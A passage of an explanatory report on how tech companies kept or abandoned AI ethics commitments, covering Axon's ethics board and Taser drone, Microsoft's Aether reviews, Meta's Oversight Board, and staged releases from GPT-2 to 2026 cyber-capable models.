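The eight opponents took the possible benefit seriously but doubted that police forces would follow the rules. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, which vary widely in quality, and officers fired by one agency often find work at another. A study of Florida found that in an average year, just under 1,100 of the state's officers had previously been fired. The board had designed its pilot for an ideal agency, but if the pilot succeeded, Axon could sell the drones to many others. Rivals might also copy the idea without the safeguards, which could tempt Axon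 to drop its own.

Research did not settle whether more Tasers would reduce violence. A study in Chicago suggested that officers used force 10% more often overall after they received Tasers, and did not use their guns less, although incidents fell after Axon changed its training materials. A British study found a 23% increase in the use of force on shifts with Taser-equipped officers, but the Tasers were not assigned at random.

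Axon could do little to meet the majority's objections, which were mostly about American policing rather than the drone. A better lock or a more accurate weapon would not have changed those eight votes. If Axon wanted to build the drone, it had to wait indefinitely or overrule its advisers. The members knew Axon had the right to overrule them, and had drawn up their safeguards partly in case it did.

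### The announcement and the resignations

On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 21 people at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022) reported that Friedman called an emergency online meeting of the board a week later, on Tuesday night. Axon was about to announce a drone for stopping school shootings. "I begged Rick not to go public," Friedman later told the technology news site The Markup.

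In a press release on Thursday 2 June, Axon (2022) said it had "formally begun development" of a remotely operated Taser drone that could disable a gunman in less than 60 seconds. It planned to link the drones to networks of security cameras, and expected a working prototype in 2023 and a complete system in 2024. The company disclosed that most of the board had voted against police use of such drones, but said the members had reviewed the idea before the shootings in Uvalde and Buffalo and that it had asked them to review it again.

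The board had only briefly discussed school shootings as a possible use. Several members thought the plan impractical because mass shooters often wear body armour and a drone cannot open doors. (Axon later suggested cutting openings in the doors.) The plan also relied on constant camera surveillance, which the board had warned Axon against for years.

That Sunday, 5 June, board member Wael Abd-Almageed told Reuters that he and eight colleagues were resigning. Smith announced a pause later the same day, according to Al Arabiya English's *Axon halts Taser drone work* (2022). On Monday, the nine wrote in the *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner". Only eight members had voted against the pilot, so at least one of the nine had voted for it and must have had concerns beyond the drone itself.

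The members' more serious charge was that Axon had broken its promise to consult them. Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) reports Smith's defence that the school drone was "an idea, not a product" and that the date he had given was not a real launch timeline. He conceded that Axon had moved quickly. But the operating principles covered products Axon was considering as well as those it was ready to launch, and Axon had announced formal development in its press release, with a date for each stage. Axon told the board shortly before the announcement, when it had already decided to go public, so the board had no real chance to discuss the plan.

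The resignations probably caused the pause. Smith promoted the plan in the days after the announcement and changed course only after news of the resignations broke. But he attributed the decision to "feedback" in general, and the drone had also drawn plenty of criticism from outside the board.

### What became of the drone

Smith set no condition for ending the pause. He said Axon would talk to "key constituencies" and find out whether the technology was viable and could address the public's concerns.

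Axon's discussions soon resembled a sales campaign. In January 2023, Friedman and colleagues noted that Smith was trying to get teachers and policymakers to accept armed drones. Axon was also promoting them at its TASERCON conference, according to the Policing Project's *ION Takeaways*. That July, the company bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. Sky-Hero had already fitted some of its machines with a distraction device as loud as a semi-automatic rifle.

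A charitable foundation that held Axon shares proposed that the company stop developing Taser drones. Axon replied that police could probably have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of fatal shootings, but it did not share the analysis when The Markup asked about it for *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). A spokesman said in September 2023 that Axon was still exploring the idea in research and development and had nothing for sale. Axon had originally expected to have a prototype that year.

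The pause remained untested as of September 2023. Smith had said from the start that Axon would keep exploring the idea, so research did not break his word. The test would come when Axon had a working drone that police forces wanted to buy, because keeping the pause would then mean giving up sales. A stricter reader could call the pause abandoned, since Smith had also said that Axon was "pausing work on this project" and research is work. His statement was vague enough to support both readings, which made it easy for Axon to keep.

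### The replacement council

The ethics board disbanded soon after the resignations. In September 2022 Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders, which advises the company on "a limited number of products per year". Axon calls the council independent, but one of the company's executive vice presidents leads it. A year later, The Markup found that the council had published no reports or operating principles on Axon's website, and Axon would not make council members available for interview.

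Axon had also taken down the old board's reports, and its former ethics page now led to Smith's letter about the pause. The reports remained available because the Policing Project had also published them, which is a practical reason to have an outside organisation staff such a board.

The board counts as abandoned. By the members' own account, Axon kept its promise to consult them for about four years. It broke that promise the first time the promise is known to have conflicted with something Smith badly wanted to do. The new council does not count as a revision of the board, because there is no public sign that it has either of the board's main powers, a written right to be consulted and the freedom to publish.

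The old board had some power because its members were respected outsiders who could embarrass Axon by resigning. Their resignations temporarily stopped the Taser drone project, which a board vote had failed to do. But they could resign only once, and Axon was then free to choose members less likely to protest. Ryan Calo, a law professor and one of the nine who resigned, told The Markup that ethics was good but "law needs to be a backstop". Max Isaacs, a lawyer at the Policing Project who had worked with the board, found it troubling that the public had to rely on companies to set up such boards.

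### Face recognition returns in Edmonton

On 2 December 2025, Axon and the police in Edmonton, Canada, announced a trial of body cameras with face recognition, which began the next day with up to 50 officers. The Associated Press reported that the software looked for 6,341 people whom the police had flagged as violent, armed or otherwise high-risk, and another 724 with serious criminal warrants. The officers were not told of any matches, which specialists reviewed later. The police planned to run the trial only in daylight, until the end of the month.

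Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, described the 2019 decision as a pause. He wrote that Axon had continued "controlled, lab-based research" during the pause and that the technology had become significantly more accurate. He called the trial early-stage field research and "not a launch", and said Axon would apply what it learned to future evaluations, including in the United States.

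Friedman told the Associated Press that a pilot was a great idea but needed transparency and accountability, and that "none of that's here". He wanted Axon to publish its evaluations, and he wanted elected legislators to debate the technology before police used it. Axon replied that a person had to review every match and that the trial would help it learn what training those reviewers needed. It also acknowledged that distance, lighting and angle affect all such systems and can reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin.

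That admission bears on one of the board's 2019 conditions, equal performance across races. Axon had not shown publicly that it met this condition. It also let each police force draw up its own watch list, although the board had opposed face recognition that customers could adapt as they liked. On other points, Axon's design followed the board's thinking. Smith promised to discard the faces of people who did not resemble anyone on the list, and to tune the software to reduce false matches, even if it then missed more suspects.

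Local oversight was limited. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reported that Edmonton's police commission reviewed the project in September 2025 and did not object, because it was only a test. Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, received the police's privacy assessment on the day of the announcement. She said the police should have obtained her approval before starting, but they disagreed, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*.

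In April 2026, CBC News obtained emails and other documents about the trial. They showed that the software's supplier was the Israeli company Corsight AI, which Axon had declined to name. The documents also included privacy concerns, including about wording that might allow the sharing of sensitive data. McLeod was still reviewing the project then, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026). Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, called the project probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada, in comments republished in Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026).

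Smith wrote that Axon was proceeding with "insights from" its new council but did not say what the council had advised. In 2019 anyone could read the ethics board's reasoning and compare it with the company's decision. This time, Axon's critics had to rely on the old board's report and documents journalists obtained.

After its 2019 promise, Axon kept face matching off its cameras for six years, though police forces wanted it, and then openly announced that it was resuming work. It presented the Edmonton trial as research, not a sale, so the narrow promise not to commercialise the technology was still in force. If Axon had agreed to stop development, as the Policing Project recorded, its laboratory research broke that promise well before Edmonton. Smith's own wording committed him to much less. He never promised to wait until the board's conditions were met, and the phrase "at this time"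 let Axon decide when to end the pause.

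## Microsoft's Aether committee and Meta's Oversight Board

Microsoft's Aether committee and Meta's Oversight Board have outlasted the boards at Google and Axon. Aether, founded in 2016, is a group of Microsoft employees who advise the company on AI. The Oversight Board, which began work in 2020, is a group of outsiders who rule on what people may post on Facebook and Meta's other platforms. It has no say in which AI models Meta releases, but it has two advantages that Google's ATEAC and Axon's ethics board lacked. Meta pays for the board in advance and has to obey some of its decisions.

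### How Microsoft reviews a sensitive use

Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher, and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded Aether, short for "AI and ethics in engineering and research". Microsoft has dated its launch to 2017. Its members have included engineers, researchers, lawyers and sales staff, and ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* mentions a representative of the chief economist's office.

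In 2017 one of Aether's working groups proposed criteria for "sensitive" uses of AI, which a special committee would review before deployment and might block. According to *Aether Committee*, an account on Horvitz's own website, a use is sensitive if there is a significant probability that it, or its misuse, will:

- cause a person significant physical or psychological injury
- damage a person's legal position or life opportunities, such as access to credit, work or healthcare
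- restrict human rights, such as privacy or peaceful assembly

Microsoft still uses these criteria almost unchanged.

A Microsoft training course, *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, describes how the company reviews sensitive uses of AI. An employee who spots a possible sensitive use reports it through a central tool. The report goes to a local "Responsible AI Champ", who has this role in addition to a regular job. The Champ gathers the facts with the Office of Responsible AI, the team that writes Microsoft's internal AI rules, and checks whether an earlier case settles the matter. According to the course, cases without a precedent go to Aether's Sensitive Uses Working Group and, if necessary, to the full committee. Aether only advises, and Microsoft's senior leadership team makes the final decision on the most sensitive and novel cases.

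Aether has since given up most of its part in this process. It helped to create the Office of Responsible AI in 2019, and the Office, led by Aether's former chief counsel, Natasha Crampton, now runs the reviews. Aether concentrates on new problems. Its experts studied GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, and OpenAI's GPT-4 months before their general release and sent recommendations to the product teams. (A joint Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board also reviewed OpenAI's models.)

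Aether's current role is harder to establish. Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview*, a help page that was online in March 2026, still listed the committee, but under research. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) lists the Office, a council of executives that meets quarterly and a committee of the board of directors as overseeing AI, but does not include Aether among them. Aether probably still exists as a source of expert advice, but it no longer has a regular role in deciding whether a product goes ahead.

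### What the reviews have changed

The Office has handled more than 1,900 sensitive-use submissions since 2019. Almost a quarter of them arrived between July 2025 and June 2026. More than 30% of that year's cases involved AI agents or other systems that act with some autonomy, and nearly 30% involved systems built for particular customers. Microsoft does not publish how many submissions it refused.

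The training course contains the most detailed public example. A law enforcement agency asked Microsoft for face recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. Aether's working group considered each use separately and would not support the traffic stops, because the technology was not mature enough to prevent harm when it made mistakes. Microsoft explained this to the agency, which dropped the idea. The working group allowed a trial inside the prisons, on condition that people kept control of the system and that the agency trained its staff and came back to Microsoft before extending it to other uses.

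This is a sensible decision, and it shows a committee doing more than approving or rejecting a whole contract. But Microsoft does not name the agency, so nobody outside can ask what happened or how much the lost work was worth. The same problem affects the company's more general claims. Horvitz's account credits the reviews with leading Microsoft to decline or limit some customer deals, and Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* relayed a similar claim in 2023. Both rest on Microsoft's word. (Its halt on selling face recognition to American police departments in 2020 was at least a public commitment.)

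In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire features of its face analysis service that were supposed to infer people's emotions. This was one change outsiders could confirm, because customers could see the features disappear. It is less clear how much credit belongs to Aether, to the Office or to outside critics, who had long argued that a face is a poor guide to what someone feels. Aether's technical work is also public. Microsoft credits the committee's working groups with tools such as Fairlearn, which helps developers find and reduce bias in AI systems. A project on authenticating media led to an industry standard for recording where an image or video came from.

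More recent cases suggest that reviewers usually shape a product instead of stopping it. The agent Copilot Cowork went through a sensitive-use review because it can act on a user's behalf, including by sending emails and managing calendars. The product team made it ask for approval before sending or changing anything, unless the user had already given permission. Microsoft offered it to a limited group in March 2026 and released it generally in June. Copilot Health, which answers medical questions using people's own records, also went through a review and opened to selected adults in the United States in May 2026. Both were staged releases of commercially important products, so the reviews are not confined to marginal business. However, Microsoft chose these examples, and both products launched.

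### The team Microsoft cut in 2023

In early 2023 Microsoft dismissed its entire ethics and society team, which was separate from Aether and the Office, as part of 10,000 job cuts. The team worked inside the company's AI organisation and helped product designers apply Microsoft's principles. A former member quoted in International Business Times' *Microsoft Axes AI Ethics And Society Team As Part Of Mass Layoffs* described writing rules where none existed. According to *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, current and former employees told the technology newsletter Platformer that Microsoft no longer had a dedicated team to tie its principles closely to product design.

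The formal reviews survived the cut. MSPoweruser's *Did Microsoft just kill its ethics and society team* listed three remaining groups: Aether, the Office of Responsible AI and an engineering team called Responsible AI Strategy in Engineering. Microsoft responded to the criticism by saying it had increased the number of people responsible for its principles over the previous six years. Even if that is true, a larger central office does not replace specialists who work alongside designers while a product is being designed. The reviews also depend on employees recognising a sensitive use and reporting it.

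The decision looked worse because Microsoft was racing to put OpenAI's technology into its products at the time. MSPoweruser relayed an executive's remarks that the company's leaders wanted to ship AI faster, and employees thought Microsoft had become less interested in the team's aims. The company kept the bodies that set rules and review cases, and cut the people most likely to slow down everyday product work. The public numbers don't show whether later reviews suffered, because they count cases and don't measure how carefully anyone examined them.

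### A board with money Meta cannot take back

Meta, then called Facebook, announced $130m for the Oversight Board in 2019 and put the money into a trust. It later committed another $150m. The contributions are irrevocable and the trust can spend them only on the board, according to the Oversight Board's announcement of the second sum. Meta therefore cannot take the money back if it dislikes a ruling. Google closed ATEAC with a short statement, but if Meta tried to do the same, the board's trustees would still have the money Meta had already paid in.

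The arrangement keeps the board running for a time but does not make it permanently independent, because the trust will eventually need more money and Meta decides whether to provide it. In 2024 Meta committed at least $30m a year for three years, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). Early in 2026 it reduced the board's funding and reportedly planned further cuts for 2027 and 2028. In May it added $13m, less than half of one year's funding at the 2024 rate. Techyes' *Meta gives Oversight Board $13 million to keep it afloat through 2028* (2026), which relays reporting by Platformer, notes that Meta may still stop paying after that.

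In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Paolo Carozza, one of the board's co-chairs, presented the May payment as a renewed commitment and wrote that Meta would keep referring difficult cases to the board and replying publicly to its recommendations. Both accounts can be right, since the extra money kept the board open but a smaller budget probably means it can take on less work. If the 2026 cut took that year's payment below $30m, Meta also broke its 2024 promise.

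### Binding rulings and advice

The board has two main powers. It can issue rulings on particular posts only, which Meta must carry out unless doing so would break the law. It can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, which Meta can refuse. Shopifreaks' *Meta commits additional $13M to keep Oversight Board running through 2028* (2026) reports that the company has 60 days to reply to a recommendation.

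The board used both powers in September 2026. It ordered Meta to remove deepfakes, realistic fake media made with AI, of a Scottish councillor and a Muslim campaigner. It also made nine recommendations and called Meta's rules on deepfakes fundamentally inadequate (Constantin, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, 2026). Meta had decided to leave the councillor's video up, but the board overruled that decision because the video contained hate speech against refugees (Oversight Board, *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, 2026). Meta had to remove the video, but it could keep the rules the board had called inadequate.

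Meta implemented about 75% of the more than 300 recommendations its Oversight Board made between 2020 and 2025, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. That rate counts a request for clearer wording the same as a demand to change how Meta treats politicians, so it cannot show whether Meta accepted the advice that mattered most. No comparable figure exists for Microsoft's reviewers or for Axon's old board.

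It also leaves out decisions on which Meta never asked for advice. In January 2025 the company announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on Community Notes, corrections that users write and rate. It relaxed its rules on hateful speech at the same time. Meta made these changes, among the largest to its moderation since the board began work, without consulting the board. This broke no promise, because Meta chooses which policy questions to send for an advisory opinion. The board criticised the company for acting hastily in April 2025, after the new rules had taken effect.

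In September 2026, as Meta prepared to test Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, the Oversight Board acknowledged that the system could benefit free expression but warned against abolishing independent fact-checks, according to a German report, *Meta: Aufsichtsgremium warnt vor der Abschaffung unabhängiger Faktenchecks* (2026). On 20 October, the board's co-chairs published a statement on Meta's handling of Brazil's elections and of an Instagram account called "No Kings", the name of a protest movement against President Trump (Oversight Board, 2026). Meta blamed technical glitches for the removal of content, while critics suspected suppression, according to *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026).

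### Why they survived

Aether and the Oversight Board have nearly opposite strengths. Microsoft's reviewers see products before launch, when they are easiest to change, but the public learns about a case only if Microsoft discloses it. The Oversight Board publishes its decisions and can embarrass Meta, but it usually reviews posts that people have already seen. Neither body can stop its company from releasing an AI model. An ethics board that combined the access of Microsoft's reviewers with the funding and publicity of Meta's board would be much stronger than either, but a company would have more reason to resist creating it.

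A sceptic could argue, with good reason, that Aether and the Oversight Board survived because they seldom threatened the business. Removing a video costs Meta almost nothing, and the company left the board out when it changed its moderation policy. Microsoft has not disclosed a case in which reviewers blocked a major product. Aether was also less involved in individual deals by the time Microsoft began putting generative AI into most of its software.

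But harmlessness cannot fully explain why Aether and the Oversight Board survived, because ATEAC and DeepMind's health panel had no veto either, and neither lasted. Aether was useful to Microsoft's managers. The review it created now helps the company identify products that new laws may treat as high-risk, so if Microsoft abolished the review, somebody else would have to do that work. The Oversight Board had money in reserve, and Meta extended its funding in May 2026 despite the board's criticism of its fact-checking changes. The extension is some evidence that Meta will tolerate public disagreement, although the earlier cut weakens that evidence.

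As of late 2026, Aether counts as revised, since Microsoft openly moved the committee's main practical power to another office and kept it as an adviser. The sensitive-use review counts as untested because outsiders cannot establish whether it led Microsoft to give up valuable business, though it may well have. Meta's promise to fund an independent board and obey its rulings on individual posts counts as kept, though the 2026 cut raises some doubt. Meta has given at least $280m that it cannot take back, and it is not known to have defied a binding ruling. A harder test will come when the current funding runs out after 2028, because Meta could then close the board without withdrawing any money it had already given.

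## The staged release of GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI published a small version of GPT-2, its text generator, and withheld the larger versions. It released those one at a time over the next nine months, while it and several universities studied how people might misuse them.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in a passage, using text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening line, the program could continue for a page or more in a matching style. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that about half its attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and that it sometimes described fires burning under water.

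OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model, the training data and the training code because it worried that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others, or automate abuse and spam. It called this decision an experiment, said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and promised to discuss the strategy publicly in six months. It did not promise to release the full model or say what evidence would persuade it to. OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could build their own copy, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

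### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI made the plan to release GPT-2 in stages after its February 2019 decision. It introduced the term "staged release" that May in an update to its original post, which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of OpenAI's position. OpenAI's final report presents the whole nine months as a single staged process, which makes the February decision look more settled than it was.

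| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with a much weaker model |
| May | 355 million | The risk was well below that of the full model, and many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | OpenAI had seen useful applications and little sign of misuse, and had begun work with outside partners |
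| November | 1.5 billion | Readers found it only slightly more convincing than the previous version, and there was no strong evidence of misuse |

(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and later corrected them.)

In August, OpenAI said it expected to release the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings, or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, changed its mind. This was the closest it came to setting a condition for withholding the full model, but it did not say how much misuse would be enough.

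The last release came on 5 November, according to ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019). Other developers had released larger models by then, but OpenAI said it had kept to its plan so that the field would have a test case of a complete staged release.

### What the partners found

OpenAI gave four universities and research centres access to the larger models. Its standard agreement barred commercial use and required partners to submit papers to OpenAI 30 days before sending them to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds. Its final report on the project, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), included results from two of the partners.

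Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of the nonprofit Politiwatch studied whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. In their early experiments, a person picked the most readable stories from each batch. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66% of the time and the two larger models' stories credible about 75% of the time, a rate statistically similar to that for real *New York Times* articles.

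Hand-picking suits a small propaganda operation, but OpenAI was also worried about mass production. For a second study, in October 2019, Kreps and McCain removed the human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program stripped out stray text such as advertisements. The researchers recruited 200 people per model through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and each person rated one story for believability, accuracy and clarity. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score out of ten:

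- 355 million parameters: 6.07
- 774 million parameters: 6.72
- 1.5 billion parameters: 6.91

The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, though the researchers expected it would be with more respondents. The largest model's advantage was mainly in its best stories. Of its 200 readers, 19 gave perfect marks, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter model. Some readers suspected fake news, but none wrote that a machine might be the author. One noticed that a story from the smallest of the three models mentioned two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea.

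OpenAI said the small gain over the 774-million-parameter model made it more inclined to release the full one. This is reasonable, but it shows a weakness of releasing models in stages. If each version is judged against the one already public, a series of small increases in danger can add up to a large one that nobody assessed as a whole. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the version released in May, and most of that increase came with the August release, before the October study. All the stories came from a single news article, so the scores may not hold for other subjects.

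The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism tested whether extremists could use GPT-2 to produce propaganda. Its researchers fine-tuned (further trained) the model on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, jihadist and anarchist. They then asked each version to complete a sentence about the greatest danger facing the world. To check whether the results fitted the ideology, they compared the distinctive words in each set and used software to sort the texts by topic. The models quickly reproduced the vocabulary and arguments of their sources, with occasional lapses, such as when the white supremacist version produced text attacking Christianity. The tests showed that extremists could use GPT-2 for propaganda, but the centre had not found any doing so.

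### Detecting the text and looking for misuse

OpenAI also tested whether software could recognise GPT-2's writing. It gave a simple detector equal numbers of human and machine samples, so guessing would have been right half the time. The detector was right 88% of the time with the smallest model and 74% with the largest. Its accuracy rose to 97% and 93% when GPT-2's word choices were limited to the 40 most likely at each step, which makes its prose more predictable. By November, a more sophisticated detector identified the full model's text with about 95% accuracy.

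A detector that was 95% accurate on both human and machine text would be inadequate on a real website. If a machine wrote 100 of every 10,000 posts, the detector would catch 95 of them but also wrongly flag 495 posts written by people. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. Fine-tuning the model made its text even harder to detect.

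Detectors trained on the output of small models did poorly on the output of larger ones, while those trained on the output of large models worked well on both. Anyone building a defence against the full GPT-2 therefore needed text from it, which was an argument for releasing the model. OpenAI had partly met this need in May by publishing samples from all four model sizes without releasing the full model.

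OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring websites and forums where people had previously organised disinformation or hate campaigns. It found people discussing GPT-2 but no malicious code and few explicit plans. Solaiman and colleagues thought that press coverage of the February announcement had caused much of this discussion, which had declined by mid-May. These people did not seem to know enough about machine learning to do much harm. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with language models, and conceded that it could not see what states or skilled criminals were doing. Its search was therefore good evidence about amateurs but weak evidence about the groups most able to run a large campaign.

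### The students who copied it

While OpenAI was gathering this evidence, others were building their own copies of GPT-2. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, spent about 200 hours, and €600–800 on cloud services, copying the full model. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* set out Leahy's plan to publish the copy on 1 July 2019 unless somebody offered a convincing reason not to. Leahy decided against publishing it after discussions with other researchers.

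Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published their own model the size of the full GPT-2 in August, after OpenAI had released the 774-million-parameter version and more than two months before it released the full one. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that the two students had no previous experience of language modelling and had adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. On most tests their copy predicted text about as well as the original. They estimated that the computing cost $50,000.

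Google provided computing power for both projects through a programme for researchers, so the students did not need a laboratory's budget. OpenAI had no control over whom Google helped. The Brown team argued that withholding the model gave little protection if so many people could reproduce it, and that publishing a copy would help others build detectors.

A pause by one company can hold back a technology only until another capable group publishes it. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters. Many developers were cautious. Grover's creators gave researchers early access before releasing their largest model, and the AI company Hugging Face kept some of its models private. But Leahy's restraint could not prevent public access to a full-sized model after the Brown release.

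OpenAI did gain about six months in which no model of that size was public, and it used them to study the smaller versions. It had little idea how long this period would last, because it did not know before the announcement how quickly other laboratories would produce similar systems. Afterwards, it was largely unable to find out how far their replications had got. The Brown release was also an unplanned test of OpenAI's fears. A comparable model was available to anyone for the rest of the summer and into the autumn, and OpenAI saw no significant move towards misuse.

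Reproducing GPT-2 later became much cheaper. In 2024 the researcher Andrej Karpathy showed how to train the smallest version in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, 2024).

### From smaller models to selected customers

OpenAI changed its approach with GPT-3 in 2020, letting developers use the model through an API instead of publishing it. An API is an interface for sending text to a model on the company's own computers and receiving its reply. It lets the company refuse requests, add safeguards, charge customers and cut them off, whereas a published model cannot be taken back. Solaiman and colleagues had warned in 2019 that a public API for producing text in bulk could help unskilled people misuse a model.

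The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* argues that the industry then largely stopped withholding models and instead released them after testing them and adding safeguards. In April 2026, however, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and did not offer it to the general public.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. In one test with flaws in Firefox, it produced 181 working exploits, while Anthropic's previous best model had produced two in several hundred attempts. It also found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For the first time, Anthropic delayed making a model widely available to its own staff, spending 24 hours checking an early version for dangerous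 behaviour.

Anthropic gave access to companies that could repair the flaws. *Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100m in credits for using the model. It said explicitly that its safety framework had not required the restriction. Like OpenAI's decision in 2019, this one was voluntary and was not triggered by a written rule.

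OpenAI's rollout in spring 2026 was less restrictive than early reports suggested. On 9 April, Axios reported that OpenAI was preparing a limited release of its own. Claw Times, a small news site, says Axios corrected its headline because OpenAI was not staggering the release of a new model. The corrected story, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), describes a cybersecurity product for a small group of partners.

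Five days later OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its existing GPT-5.4 that refused fewer requests for security work. OpenAI said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it would start with vetted security firms, organisations and researchers, and planned to expand its wider access programme to thousands of individuals who had verified their identity. It did not think it appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", which reads as a criticism of Anthropic's short list. In May, two weeks after releasing GPT-5.5, it again offered a specialised version to a limited group, according to *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Unlike Anthropic, which restricted its best model altogether, OpenAI restricted the variants with weaker safeguards.

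Anthropic's restriction on public access lasted nine weeks. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same Mythos class with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). A less restricted model, Claude Mythos 5, went only to selected partners at first, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI.

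The basic idea of staged release had stayed the same since 2019. A company gives some people early access, uses the delay to study the risks or prepare defences, and assumes that others will soon build something similar. Companies also still decided who got access and when to widen it. This began to change in June 2026, when two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Altman agreed to a limited rollout but told staff it was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement.

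Three other things had changed by 2026. In 2019 OpenAI gave early access to its larger models only to a few partners for research, whereas the later companies gave their strongest tools to customers they trusted, which favours large and well-connected organisations. The danger was also much better documented, since Mythos Preview had found real flaws, while GPT-2's critics had been arguing about harms nobody had yet seen. Withholding a model also meant losing more sales. OpenAI eventually gave GPT-2 away, so the delay cost it no revenue, but Anthropic was holding back a product for which it charged partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

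### Was OpenAI right to wait?

From the start, some researchers thought the decision a sensible precaution, and others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), an essay on the site of the teaching group fast.ai, set out a case for releasing the model. Its author was not ready to say whether OpenAI should have done so, but made the case because that side had received little careful thought. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* supported OpenAI's decision.

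Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, which is hard to prove or disprove. OpenAI certainly got attention, and it advertised for staff at the end of its first and last announcements. But a company interested only in publicity would have had little reason to spend nine months on studies and then publish awkward results, including the finding that its detector was not good enough. The critics had a stronger case that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger of this particular model, since the harms it feared did not visibly follow the full release.

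Others objected that OpenAI was closing off science. The restrictions on GPT-2 were temporary, except that OpenAI published only part of the training data. Gokaslan and Cohen built a public substitute for the data, which people were still downloading almost 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). The objection was more accurate as a prediction of what OpenAI would do later. OpenAI had said in February 2019 that it expected safety concerns to reduce its publishing over time, and outsiders could study GPT-3 only through the company's interface. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to share less, so safety may not have been the main reason.

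Defenders said the staged release was practice for more dangerous models. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought it achieved little because GPT-2 was so easy to copy, but that it might set a useful precedent. For several years it hardly did, since companies preferred safeguards to delays. The defence looks stronger now that Anthropic has restricted Mythos Preview, in 2026. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who helped write the February 2019 announcement, later co-founded Anthropic, so the GPT-2 release plausibly influenced the decision, though the company might well have done the same without it, given what its new model could do. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted the company's caution, though he thought that calling a model too dangerous to release was a great way to create excitement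 about it.

Practice on a weak model may also lead people to take the next warning less seriously. Clark has become warier since the release. Looking back at GPT-2 in 2024, he said that it is hard to predict how severe future risks will be, and that using imagined risks to justify policy now is a problem (quoted in Willison, 2024). He still supported the announcement's proposal that governments monitor AI systems more systematically.

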